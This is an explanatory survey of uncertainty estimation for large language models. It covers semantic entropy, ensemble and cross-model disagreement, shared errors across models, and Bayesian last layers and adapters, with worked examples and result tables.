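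Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) state in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the method detects only some false answers, which they call confabulations and define as both wrong and arbitrary. A self-consistent error is not arbitrary in this sense, and its semantic entropy is zero.

Some papers, including *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), classify semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty because it describes the spread of answers under one given model. That label can mislead, because semantic entropy is also high when a model guesses because it lacks a fact, and that uncertainty is epistemic. This is why semantic entropy can predict errors on factual questions.

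### Comparing the predictions of several models

An ensemble is a set of models that all receive the same input. If M models predict the distributions p₁, …, p_M, their average p̄ is the pooled prediction, and the usual measure of ensemble disagreement is

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ),

the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the members. This is the mutual-information term from the textbook decomposition, with M actual models in place of the many imagined ones. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes it as the mutual information between the prediction and the identity of the ensemble member. In other words, D measures how much an answer reveals about which model gave it.

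Suppose two models each divide their probability between two answers, A and B, and B is right. The table gives three cases, with entropies in bits.

| Model 1, A/B | Model 2, A/B | Pooled entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When both models are split 50/50, both are uncertain, but their disagreement is zero because they make the same prediction. Sampling either model would reveal the uncertainty. When the models are confident of opposite answers, sampling either one alone would suggest near certainty, and only comparing them shows that at least one is wrong. When both give 99% to A, which is the wrong answer, every score in the table is low. Neither more samples nor a better formula can detect this shared error from these two predictions.

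Low disagreement can mean that the models are all correct, that they are equally uncertain, or that they make the same mistake. The entropy of each model's predictions identifies the cases where they are uncertain. An operator needs information from outside the ensemble to tell correct agreement from shared error.

### Deep ensembles and their cost

Researchers used ensembles, or groups of neural networks, to improve accuracy before studying them as a way to estimate uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, was by its own account the first work to test ensembles for this purpose. It presented the method as a simple alternative to approximating a probability distribution over a network's weights, and showed that it could scale to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

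To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights. The developer hopes the models will agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where the data leave it open. This is not guaranteed, because the models' shared design and data can lead them all to the same mistake.

Training an ensemble is practical for small image classifiers. For a large language model, an ensemble of five requires five full training runs, and all five models must then process every question. Kuhn and colleagues used a single model partly because the cost of training several is "often prohibitive". Researchers have tried to reduce this cost by using models that other organisations have already trained, or by building several models that share most of their training.

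### Borrowing other companies' models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Their method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on commercial models. A separate model converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine between their vectors. For the model under test, the researchers calculate

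sampling disagreement = 1 − average similarity among its own answers,

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the ensemble's,

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − sampling disagreement.

For example, a model's answers might have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.60 to those of the ensemble. Its sampling disagreement is then 0.05, its total uncertainty is 0.40, and its cross-model disagreement is the difference, 0.35. If its own answers also had an average similarity of only 0.60, its total uncertainty would still be 0.40, but its cross-model disagreement would be zero because its answers would differ from the ensemble's no more than from each other.

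The researchers used the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. Seven were sets of questions, and the others covered maths, translation and summaries. To compare the measures fairly using the same number of answers, they calculated total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five models and sampling disagreement from ten answers by one model. Measuring total uncertainty still requires an operator to run five models instead of one.

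Cross-model disagreement was most useful where a model seemed most certain. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest sampling disagreement, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones, and this difference weakened as sampling disagreement rose. The table gives AUROCs for six of the tasks, averaged over the five models, and the number of wrong answers among each model's 100 answers.

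| Task | Ten answers from one model | Two answers from each of five | Errors per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | 0.58 | 0.73 | 29–42 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 0.66 | 0.80 | 3–7 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3–9 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 35–50 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 0.62 | 0.65 | 31–65 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.56 | 20–35 |

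The gain on HotpotQA is the most convincing, because each model made dozens of errors. The gains on CoQA and translation look almost as large but depend on three to nine errors per model. Over all models and tasks combined, the AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746. It also rose on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

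The benefit for abstention was smaller. When the models declined the most uncertain fifth of the HotpotQA questions, they got 69.2% of the rest right with total uncertainty as the score and 66.2% with sampling disagreement. At this abstention rate, total uncertainty gave higher accuracy on eight of the ten tasks and lower accuracy on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. When the models declined only a tenth of the questions, the two scores did about equally well on most tasks. Averaged over all abstention rates, the error rate was lower with total uncertainty on every task.

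Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement predicted errors better on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). The method depends on right answers being alike and wrong answers being different. Summaries don't meet this condition, because two good summaries of an article can have little in common.

Including other models' answers can also make the uncertainty score less accurate for a model that knows more than the rest of the ensemble, since the others will disagree with its right answers. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and its AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.626 when the score included the other models' answers. But on TriviaQA, total uncertainty still beat sampling disagreement for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though the models it was compared with were about a quarter of its size.

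### Mistakes that models share

Comparing models exposes an error only if at least one of them doesn't make it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, two wrong models chose the same option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

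When two models on HELM are both wrong, comparing their answers would reveal a problem only about 40% of the time. Comparison may reveal errors more often in free-text answers, because there are more ways to be wrong. That could partly explain why Hamidieh and colleagues got useful results from models that probably share much of their training data.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, had more errors in common, so choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. But more accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will choose the same option on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company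 Writer did so on 99.87% of such questions, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Shared training may not explain all of this agreement. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would raise agreement even between models with nothing in common. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, and would make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve. But if the best available models really do tend to make the same mistakes, whatever the reason, their agreement gives an operator weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

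Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this inflated the scores of less accurate models, because their wrong answers counted as correct when the grader had made the same mistakes. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company as the grader.

### Why disagreement shrinks in larger models

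Kirsch describes how averaging can also make disagreement disappear. The two models above that are confident of opposite answers have an average prediction of 50/50, and so does a second pair with the same split. A developer who treats each pair as a single model and compares the pairs will measure no disagreement, although the models within each pair disagree almost completely.

The general argument works in the same way. Let each of several groups contain M independently trained models. As M grows, the average prediction of every group approaches the same value, namely the average over all models that the training procedure could produce. The disagreement between groups therefore goes to zero. An exact identity shows where it goes:

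disagreement among all models = disagreement between groups + disagreement within groups.

Only the disagreement within groups remains, and it cannot be measured from the groups' averages alone. Kirsch confirmed the effect by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups of different sizes. With larger groups, measured disagreement on unfamiliar images fell and became less useful for recognising them as unfamiliar.

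Kirsch suggests that a single large network may itself behave like an ensemble, because each layer averages over many internal units. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its disagreement would shrink as the networks grew. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting ten different sub-networks from one wide network.

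Kirsch acknowledges that these results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it. The experiments also did not include any language models. A smaller disagreement score is not necessarily worse. In the digit experiment, the wider networks' scores were smaller but worked slightly better for recognising unfamiliar images.

### How much of the error disagreement reveals

If disagreement between models shrinks as they grow, the errors it misses might shrink faster or more slowly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares the two. A model's loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Subtracting this floor, E, leaves the reducible loss, which a better model could avoid. Ravanbakhsh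 and colleagues show that a well-calibrated model's reducible loss equals its epistemic uncertainty on average.

The researchers then pool the predictions of the ensemble's S members by averaging their log-probabilities:

q_pool(y) = (1/Z) × [q₁(y) × … × q_S(y)]^(1/S),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The pool never has a higher loss than the members have on average, and the difference is called the spread. This gives the identity

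(average member loss − E) = (average member loss − pool loss) + (pool loss − E).

The left side is the members' average reducible loss. The first term on the right, the spread, is the visible part because it comes from differences between the members. It equals −log Z averaged over the text, so anyone with the predictions can calculate it without the right answers. The last term is the invisible part, which includes every error that the members share.

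The three pairs of models in the earlier table show how the split works. The question has only one right answer, B, so the floor is zero.

| Model 1, A/B | Model 2, A/B | Average loss (bits) | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 |

The shared error has the highest loss of the three cases, and disagreement between the models reveals none of it. The 50/50 pair has a loss of 1 bit, but how much of that the models could remove depends on the floor, the lowest achievable loss. If A and B were the sides of a fair coin, the floor would be 1 bit and the models would have nothing left to learn.

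Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread for 72 combinations of public models and for their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. In the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, developers had trained the same model several times with different random seeds. For Qwen, the researchers paired models of similar size from two generations, which also differ in training data and methods. They tested the public models on web pages collected in August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

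Spread fell with the number of parameters N, roughly as N^(−γ) with γ between 0.08 and 0.20. Each tenfold increase in size cut the spread by 17% to 37%. The invisible part fell faster, by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks in larger language models, as Kirsch's hypothesis predicts, but makes up a growing share of the reducible loss. In the Delphi family, this share rose from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion, assuming the highest floor that the researchers considered possible.

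Even so, most of the uncertainty stays invisible. The table gives the visible share that the fitted curves predict for trillion-parameter models.

| Family | Largest model in the fit (parameters) | Visible share at a trillion | Range for plausible floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level models | 0.17 billion | 13% | 11–14% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 1.3 billion | 17% | 10–20% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 1.3 billion | 19% | 11–23% |
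| Pythia | 0.4 billion | 19% | 12–23% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 20% | 11–25% |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 14.8 billion | 33% | 17–42% |

These are long extrapolations, since a trillion parameters is about 70 times the size of the largest Qwen models in the fit and about 2,500 times the size of the largest Pythia models. The Qwen pairs have the highest predicted share, possibly because the models in each pair differ in more than the random seed, but the families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

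The floor is another source of doubt, because nobody knows how unpredictable text is. The researchers' best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is 1.44 bits), with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model they tested had achieved. If the floor were lower, more of the loss would be reducible and the visible share would be smaller. Below a threshold between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the public model family, the visible share would fall as models get larger instead of rising. The decline in spread does not depend on the floor.

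Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran a check that avoids estimating a single floor by using a larger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. The visible share again rose overall with model size in all five groups of models. In the largest public models, spread predicted the gap to the larger model better than a linear probe did.

The growing visible share is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models have more errors in common, because the two studies measure different things. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average over every token of ordinary web text, mostly within one family of models. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that two models both get wrong, and mostly compare models from different families. Their measurement is closer to the task of catching wrong answers. A visible share of 20% does not mean that disagreement would flag 20% of a model's mistakes.

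In these experiments, one larger model usually predicted ordinary text better than an ensemble with the same total number of parameters and the same training data. According to the fitted curves, two Pythia models would beat one model of twice the size only once each had at least 2.9 trillion parameters, and possibly as many as 1,600 trillion. Ensembles did better on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the members disagreed more and some ensembles already beat the larger model. For now, the main reason to train an ensemble for general text is the uncertainty estimate.

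### Saving money by sharing training

A developer can save compute by training one model part of the way, then copying it and training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their character-level models, the largest of which had 170 million parameters. The table compares the spread for pairs of these copies with the spread for pairs of models trained separately from the start.

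| Share of training in common | Spread retained |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |
| 62.5%, then adapters only | 9–18% |

The lost share of the spread roughly follows

lost share = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

For models that share half their training, this gives a 63% loss of spread. That figure is interpolated, because the researchers did not split any models at the halfway point. Most of the diversity that makes an ensemble useful seems to arise early in training, so the ensembles that take the least compute to train are also the least informative. Large models may lose somewhat less. After sharing 62.5% of their training, the largest models kept 38% of their spread, compared with 25% to 32% for the smaller ones.

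The table's last row is for adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of low-rank weights added to a frozen model. An ensemble of adapters needs much less memory than an ensemble of full models, because all its members share the same frozen model. But pairs of adapters had a quarter to half the spread of pairs of models whose weights were all trained further from the same point. Larger adapters still had less spread than those models. Even the pooled predictions of two adapters had a higher loss than the predictions of a single model whose weights were all trained further.

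Rewarding the members for disagreeing does not solve the problem either. When the researchers added such a reward to the training of one copy, the spread rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' average loss rose by almost as much, so the pooled prediction hardly improved. The extra disagreement came mostly from making one model worse. An operator who saw only the higher disagreement score would wrongly conclude that the ensemble had uncovered more of the original uncertainty.

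The adapter experiment used small models that continued to train on the same kind of text. In practice, developers usually add adapters to teach a model a new task, and the ensemble members could then differ usefully in what they learn about it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention a study of classification tasks that reported good diversity and calibration for adapter ensembles, though it compared them with other models that shared a starting point. Adapters cannot easily produce disagreement about facts that the frozen model had already learned wrongly. The same limit applies to Bayesian adapters, which replace the separate members with a probability distribution over the adapter's weights.

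## Uncertainty from a distribution over the last layer or an adapter

An ensemble contains a handful of the many sets of weights that would fit the training data about equally well. A Bayesian method describes all of them at once, with a probability distribution over the weights given the data, known as the posterior. The prediction for a new question x is the average over that distribution,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

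where D is the training data and θ the weights. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network with billions of weights. Researchers approximate the posterior instead, and usually restrict it to a small part of the network, such as the final layer or an adapter, while the other weights stay fixed.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation converts an ordinary network into a Bayesian one after training has finished. The first step, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) sets it out, is to find the weights θ* that minimise

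L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Training with a penalty on large weights already does this. The penalty corresponds to a prior belief that each weight is close to zero, with variance 1/λ. Under this prior, L is the negative log posterior plus a constant, so θ* is the most probable set of weights.

The next step is to measure how the loss curves around θ*. The slope there is zero, so for nearby weights

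L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the data have fixed the weights in that direction. If it is flat, many different values fit about as well. Taking the exponential of −L turns this bowl into a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance S = H⁻¹, which is wide where the loss is flat. The last step is to average the network's predictions over the Gaussian.

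The result describes only one bowl. Networks trained from different random starts can end up in different bowls, and Gillis and Trappenberg credit this variety for the strong results of full ensembles. H also contains a trillion second derivatives for a million weights, which is the main reason for restricting the method to one layer.

### The last layer, by hand

Take a final layer that answers yes or no. It receives the activations f(x), here called features, and computes a score a = wᵀf(x). The probability of "yes" is σ(a). If the weights w have a Gaussian distribution with mean w* and covariance S, the score is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean and variance are

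m = w*ᵀf(x) and v = f(x)ᵀ S f(x).

The average of σ(a) over this distribution has no exact formula. But σ(a) is close to Φ(a√(π/8)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, and the average of Φ does have one. Substituting it gives the probit approximation:

p(yes | x) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

With m = 2 and v = 0, the probability is σ(2) = 0.88, the same as for an ordinary network. Raising v to 8 makes the square root 2.04, which shrinks the score to 0.98 and lowers the probability to 0.73.

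A small example shows where v comes from. For this kind of layer, the curvature is

H = Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) fₙfₙᵀ + λI.

Suppose there are only two features, and the training set has 200 examples with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). Both fitted weights are about 1, and λ is 0.3. The layer gives each training example a probability of about 0.73, so each adds about 0.2 to the curvature for its feature's weight. Including λ, the total curvature is 40.3 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, so their variances are 0.025 and 2. Two new inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 2), both have m = 2, so an ordinary layer would give each a probability of 88%. But v is 0.1 for (2, 0), which resembles 200 training examples, and 8 for (0, 2), which resembles only one. The Bayesian layer therefore gives a probability of 88% for (2, 0) and 73% for (0, 2).

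The correction matters most far from the training data. Multiplying the features (0, 2) by ten raises m to 20, and an ordinary layer gives a probability of nearly 100%. But because v rises a hundredfold, to 800, the Bayesian probability is only 76%. The averaging never moves a yes-or-no probability across 0.5, so it doesn't change the answer. However, it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, which Platt scaling cannot do.

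### The same activations, a different question

A correctness probe on the final layer takes the same vector f(x) as input, but it is trained on answers labeled right or wrong. The variance v measures how far f(x) lies from the directions that the training examples covered, and it hardly depends on the labels.

The two can give different results when a familiar-looking question gets a wrong answer. For example, suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of school science questions, and a user then asks in which month the Earth is closest to the Sun. The model answers "July", which is a common misconception; the right answer is January. Because the question looks like the training questions, v is small and the model's confidence stays high. A probe could flag the answer if its training data included similar mistakes, or if the activations carry a more general sign of error. But it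 may still miss the mistake, since Cheang and colleagues found that probes were also poor at detecting wrong answers based on strong associations.

Conversely, an easy sum written in Roman numerals may have features unlike anything in the training data, which would make v large even if the model gets the sum right. More training data would not fix the problem with the July answer, because every new example adds to H and shrinks v, whether or not the layer's answers to such questions are true. A low v therefore means that more examples of the same kind would barely change the layer's weights.

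Developers could also use both, because a linear probe is a logistic regression and the formulas above apply to it directly. The value of v would then be large for answers unlike any in the probe's training set, which would let an operator know that the probe was extrapolating.

### Learning the spread during training

The Laplace approximation adds uncertainty to features that a network has already learned. A variational last layer, which Harrison and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns the mean and covariance of the weights as part of training. Like other variational methods, it maximises an objective of the form

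(average log-probability of the training labels) − KL(q ‖ prior),

where q is the Gaussian over the last layer's weights and KL measures how far q has moved from the prior. The first part rewards weights that fit the data, and the second stops the Gaussian from collapsing to a point without good reason.

*probly* (2026) presents a software library for uncertainty estimation that gives each possible output its own Gaussian over weights, with covariance LLᵀ. L is either triangular or diagonal, and the diagonal form ignores correlations between weights. One pass through the network produces a Gaussian over the scores, from which the library draws 100 samples. Sampling takes little compute because the samples reuse the same features. Storage is harder because, for activations with 3,584 entries, the size in Qwen2.5-7B, a triangular L holds 6.4 million values, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens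 would need almost a trillion. The library uses diagonal matrices even for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) objects that a Bayesian last layer represents uncertainty only about the linear readout. This covers where to draw a flat boundary through the feature space, but not whether the boundary should be curved. The distribution over scores is also always Gaussian, which rules out skew and heavy tails. The paper argues that these limits make the method unreliable where data are sparse, which is where an operator most needs it.

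An epistemic neural network drops the explicit distribution over weights. It takes a random vector z as a second input and produces a different prediction for each z. In the version called an epinet, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2023, a small network reads the main network's features along with z and adds a correction:

output(x, z) = main network(x) + small network(f(x), z).

Part of the small network, called the epinet, keeps its random initial weights. Training adjusts the rest to cancel the variation these weights cause on inputs like the training data, so predictions should still vary with the random input z on unfamiliar inputs. An operator runs the main network once and the epinet many times. Gillis and Trappenberg class the epinet with ensembles that share everything but their last layer. Like a last-layer posterior, it therefore cannot distinguish two questions that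 the main network maps to the same features.

### Bayesian adapters

For large language models, researchers have mostly placed the distribution over the weights of an adapter. An adapter changes a frozen weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. The rank r is small, often 8, so the adapter has a few million weights instead of billions.

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, call Laplace-LoRA, published by Yang and colleagues in 2024, the first success of this approach. It fine-tunes an adapter in the usual way and then fits a Gaussian around the result. The score variance for a new question is

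Λ = J Σ Jᵀ,

where Σ is the covariance of the adapter's weights and J holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to those weights. This is the last-layer formula in a more general form, because the derivative of a score with respect to the last layer's weights is f(x). Getting J for an adapter spread through the network takes a backward pass for every question, which is slow and needs a lot of memory.

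Later methods avoid the Hessian. The table shows what each one treats as random and how many trainable parameters it adds to the 3.8 million in an ordinary adapter for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | What varies | How the method sets the spread | Extra numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA (2024) | A and B | From curvature, after training | None |
| BLoB (2024) | A | Learns it during training | 1.6 million |
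| ScalaBL (2025) | r numbers between B and A | Learns it during training | 912 |
| Training-free Bayesianization (2025) | A | One noise scale, found by search | None |

ScalaBL (Samplawski and colleagues) writes the adapter as B diag(s) A and makes only the r numbers in s random, so the number of extra parameters doesn't depend on the width of the model. Training-free Bayesianization adds noise to a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount that leaves the loss on a reference dataset almost unchanged.

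Two methods are designed to make the uncertainty estimate optional. In *BaLoRA* (2026), the noise on A depends on the input, but the average weights work exactly like an ordinary adapter. An operator who doesn't need an uncertainty estimate can merge them into the model without extra computation. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) offers the same choice. Its training takes 1.23 times as long as an ordinary adapter's, compared with 4.19 times for an older variational method.

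The choice of prior can strongly affect these methods. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that an earlier setting of its Laplace baseline produced noise 25 to 45 times as large as the adapter's weights, so the sampled models gave nearly equal probability to every first token. Tuning the prior automatically failed because most directions in the adapter had no measurable curvature in 200 examples. In those directions, the width of the posterior depends only on the chosen λ.

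*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits the posterior around an untrained adapter, in which B is still zero. Because small changes to A then have no effect on the output, the data don't affect the uncertainty in A.

### Accuracy, calibration and cost

Samplawski and colleagues tested ordinary and Bayesian adapters on multiple-choice questions. With Qwen2.5-7B and a small training set from Winogrande, which asks who or what a blank in a sentence refers to, the calibration error was 0.201 for an ordinary adapter, 0.089 for ScalaBL and 0.079 for BLoB. Accuracy was about 79% for all three. Laplace-LoRA's calibration error varied widely between datasets. It was the lowest of these methods on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, at 0.019, but on the science questions of ARC-Challenge it was 0.379, compared with 0.101 for the ordinary adapter.

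The advantage shrank in a larger model. With Qwen2.5-32B, BLoB reduced the calibration error on Winogrande from 0.129 to 0.075 but lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 84.9%. On OpenBookQA, the ordinary adapter was already well calibrated, with an error of 0.022, and BLoB was slightly worse, at 0.025. Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor.

Unfamiliar questions were harder for every method. After training on OpenBookQA, the 7-billion-parameter models answered 100 undergraduate chemistry questions. Calibration error rose from 0.064 to 0.233 for the ordinary adapter and from 0.022 to 0.162 for BLoB, the Bayesian adapter. BLoB was still better calibrated, but an operator could not have relied on its probabilities.

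Temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one number fitted to separate labelled examples, gives much of the improvement on familiar questions with less computation. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, compared it with these methods in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. They used Qwen3 models, and ten samples for each method that needs sampling. The table gives their results on ARC-Challenge.

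| Method | Accuracy, 0.6B model | Calibration error, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B model | Calibration error, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.601 | 0.363 | 0.780 | 0.200 |
| Ordinary adapter, temperature scaling | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.780 | 0.064 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.623 | 0.245 | 0.789 | 0.147 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.583 | 0.057 | 0.771 | 0.183 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | 0.604 | 0.224 | 0.779 | 0.145 |
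| BLoB | 0.633 | 0.045 | 0.791 | 0.072 |
| ScalaBL | 0.628 | 0.122 | 0.788 | 0.072 |

On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, calibrated the adapter better than any Bayesian method did. The researchers conclude that anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

They also question the tests used in earlier papers. Fine-tuning Qwen3 raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, because the model already knew most of the answers. With so little to learn, Bayesian fine-tuning becomes a compute-intensive way to recalibrate the model. They therefore added tasks where fine-tuning helps more, such as working out the output of a logic circuit, where accuracy rose from 38.7% to 84.2%.

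On Winogrande, Bayesian adapters gave better uncertainty estimates than an ordinary adapter when the training set was small, but by about 10,000 examples all the methods performed similarly. Temperature scaling had an unusual advantage on this dataset because the validation set had 30,164 labelled examples, while the smallest training set had 160. A developer with so few training examples would rarely have such a large validation set.

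Another experiment used disagreement between samples from the posterior to choose which examples to label next. Training started with ten labelled examples, and each round added the ten on which the samples disagreed most. By the end, every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA assigned higher probabilities to the right answers than the ordinary adapter did.

Results were more mixed on medical scans blurred with heavy noise. Bayesian adapters became less confident on the questions they got wrong, while ordinary adapters stayed confident, but temperature scaling again did about as well as the Bayesian adapters.

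The Gym reports accuracy, calibration error, the average log-probability of the right answer and the Brier score, but not AUROC, so ranking remains largely untested. The Brier scores on the smallest model suggest a real gain, with 0.479 for BLoB and 0.544 for temperature scaling (summed over all four options; lower is better), though some of that difference comes from BLoB's higher accuracy.

Sampling an adapter's weights also takes time. Each sample changes layers throughout the network, so ten samples require ten full passes. The passes run one after another, so peak memory stays close to that of an ordinary adapter. Laplace-LoRA was slower than an ordinary adapter and needed far more memory as the model grew. A last-layer posterior avoids the extra time and memory because the operator computes the features once and repeats only the final step.

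Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, apply the Laplace approximation to weights the model already has. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. The researchers fit a Gaussian to the second weight matrix of each expert, using low-rank approximations to keep the calculation manageable. The method adds no parameters and needs only one trained model. On Winogrande, they report that the calibration error of Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 0.312 to 0.031, compared with 0.052 for Laplace-LoRA, while accuracy stayed near 67%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model's calibration error fell only from 0.140 to 0.115. DeepSeekMoE-16B's error on MMLU rose from 0.101 to 0.115, although the researchers claim the best calibration on every benchmark.

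There are reasons to give this study little weight. It lists temperature scaling as a baseline but omits it from the results tables. The reported accuracies are also strangely regular. For all six methods, DeepSeekMoE's accuracy is exactly 3.0 points higher than Qwen1.5-MoE's on the small Winogrande set and exactly 1.0 point higher on the medium set. In the test on unfamiliar questions, DeepSeekMoE's accuracy on the small set is 95% of its earlier value for every method, with identical standard deviations. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce these patterns.

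### Whether the last layer is enough

A last-layer posterior treats the features as certain. If the earlier layers have learned a poor representation of some topic, f(x)ᵀSf(x) does not directly reflect that. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that last-layer methods therefore underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

Their comparison is with a posterior over all the weights of a linearised network, meaning one whose output changes in proportion to small changes in the weights. Each weight then has its own feature, the derivative of the output with respect to it. The last layer's features are the activations f(x), and the earlier layers contribute millions or billions more. The full calculation is too expensive for a large network, so the researchers fit a matrix A that predicts the earlier layers' derivatives from f(x).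 If F holds the features of the training examples and s² is the noise in the labels, the two variances are

last layer only: v = fᵀ (FᵀF/s² + I)⁻¹ f,

with the correction: v = fᵀ (FᵀF/s² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹ f.

Adding AᵀA can only make I larger, so the inverse of the sum is at most I. This makes the matrix in the outer brackets smaller and its inverse larger, so the corrected variance is never below the original.

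A larger variance may not be more accurate, so the theorem needs experimental support. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues report better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than with a standard last layer on tabular and image data, but they did not test language models. Their correction depends only on f(x), so it still can't distinguish two inputs with the same final activations.

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They compare the same two kinds of posterior, one over the last layer and one over all the weights of a linearised network. Their theoretical measure is the marginal likelihood, the probability a Bayesian model gives the training labels before seeing them. They calculate its limit as the network's width and the number of training examples grow in proportion.

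With suitable settings, both versions reach the best possible value when each layer has far more units than there are training examples. The full version has an advantage only when there are far more examples than units in a layer. That case is common. For example, one standard image classifier has 2,048 units in its last layer and was trained on 1.28 million images. But when the researchers trained small networks, the last-layer version did worse at first and better by the end.

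The theory depends on strong assumptions. The network has random weights, as it would before training, and the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. The labels are random numbers unrelated to the inputs, so there is no pattern for better features to capture. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not directly cover trained networks on realistic data, and they rely largely on experiments to support their case.

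In their language experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They sampled from each posterior and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. Using this variation to separate right classifications from wrong ones gave the following AUROC over five runs.

| Posterior over | AUROC | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
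| All weights | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

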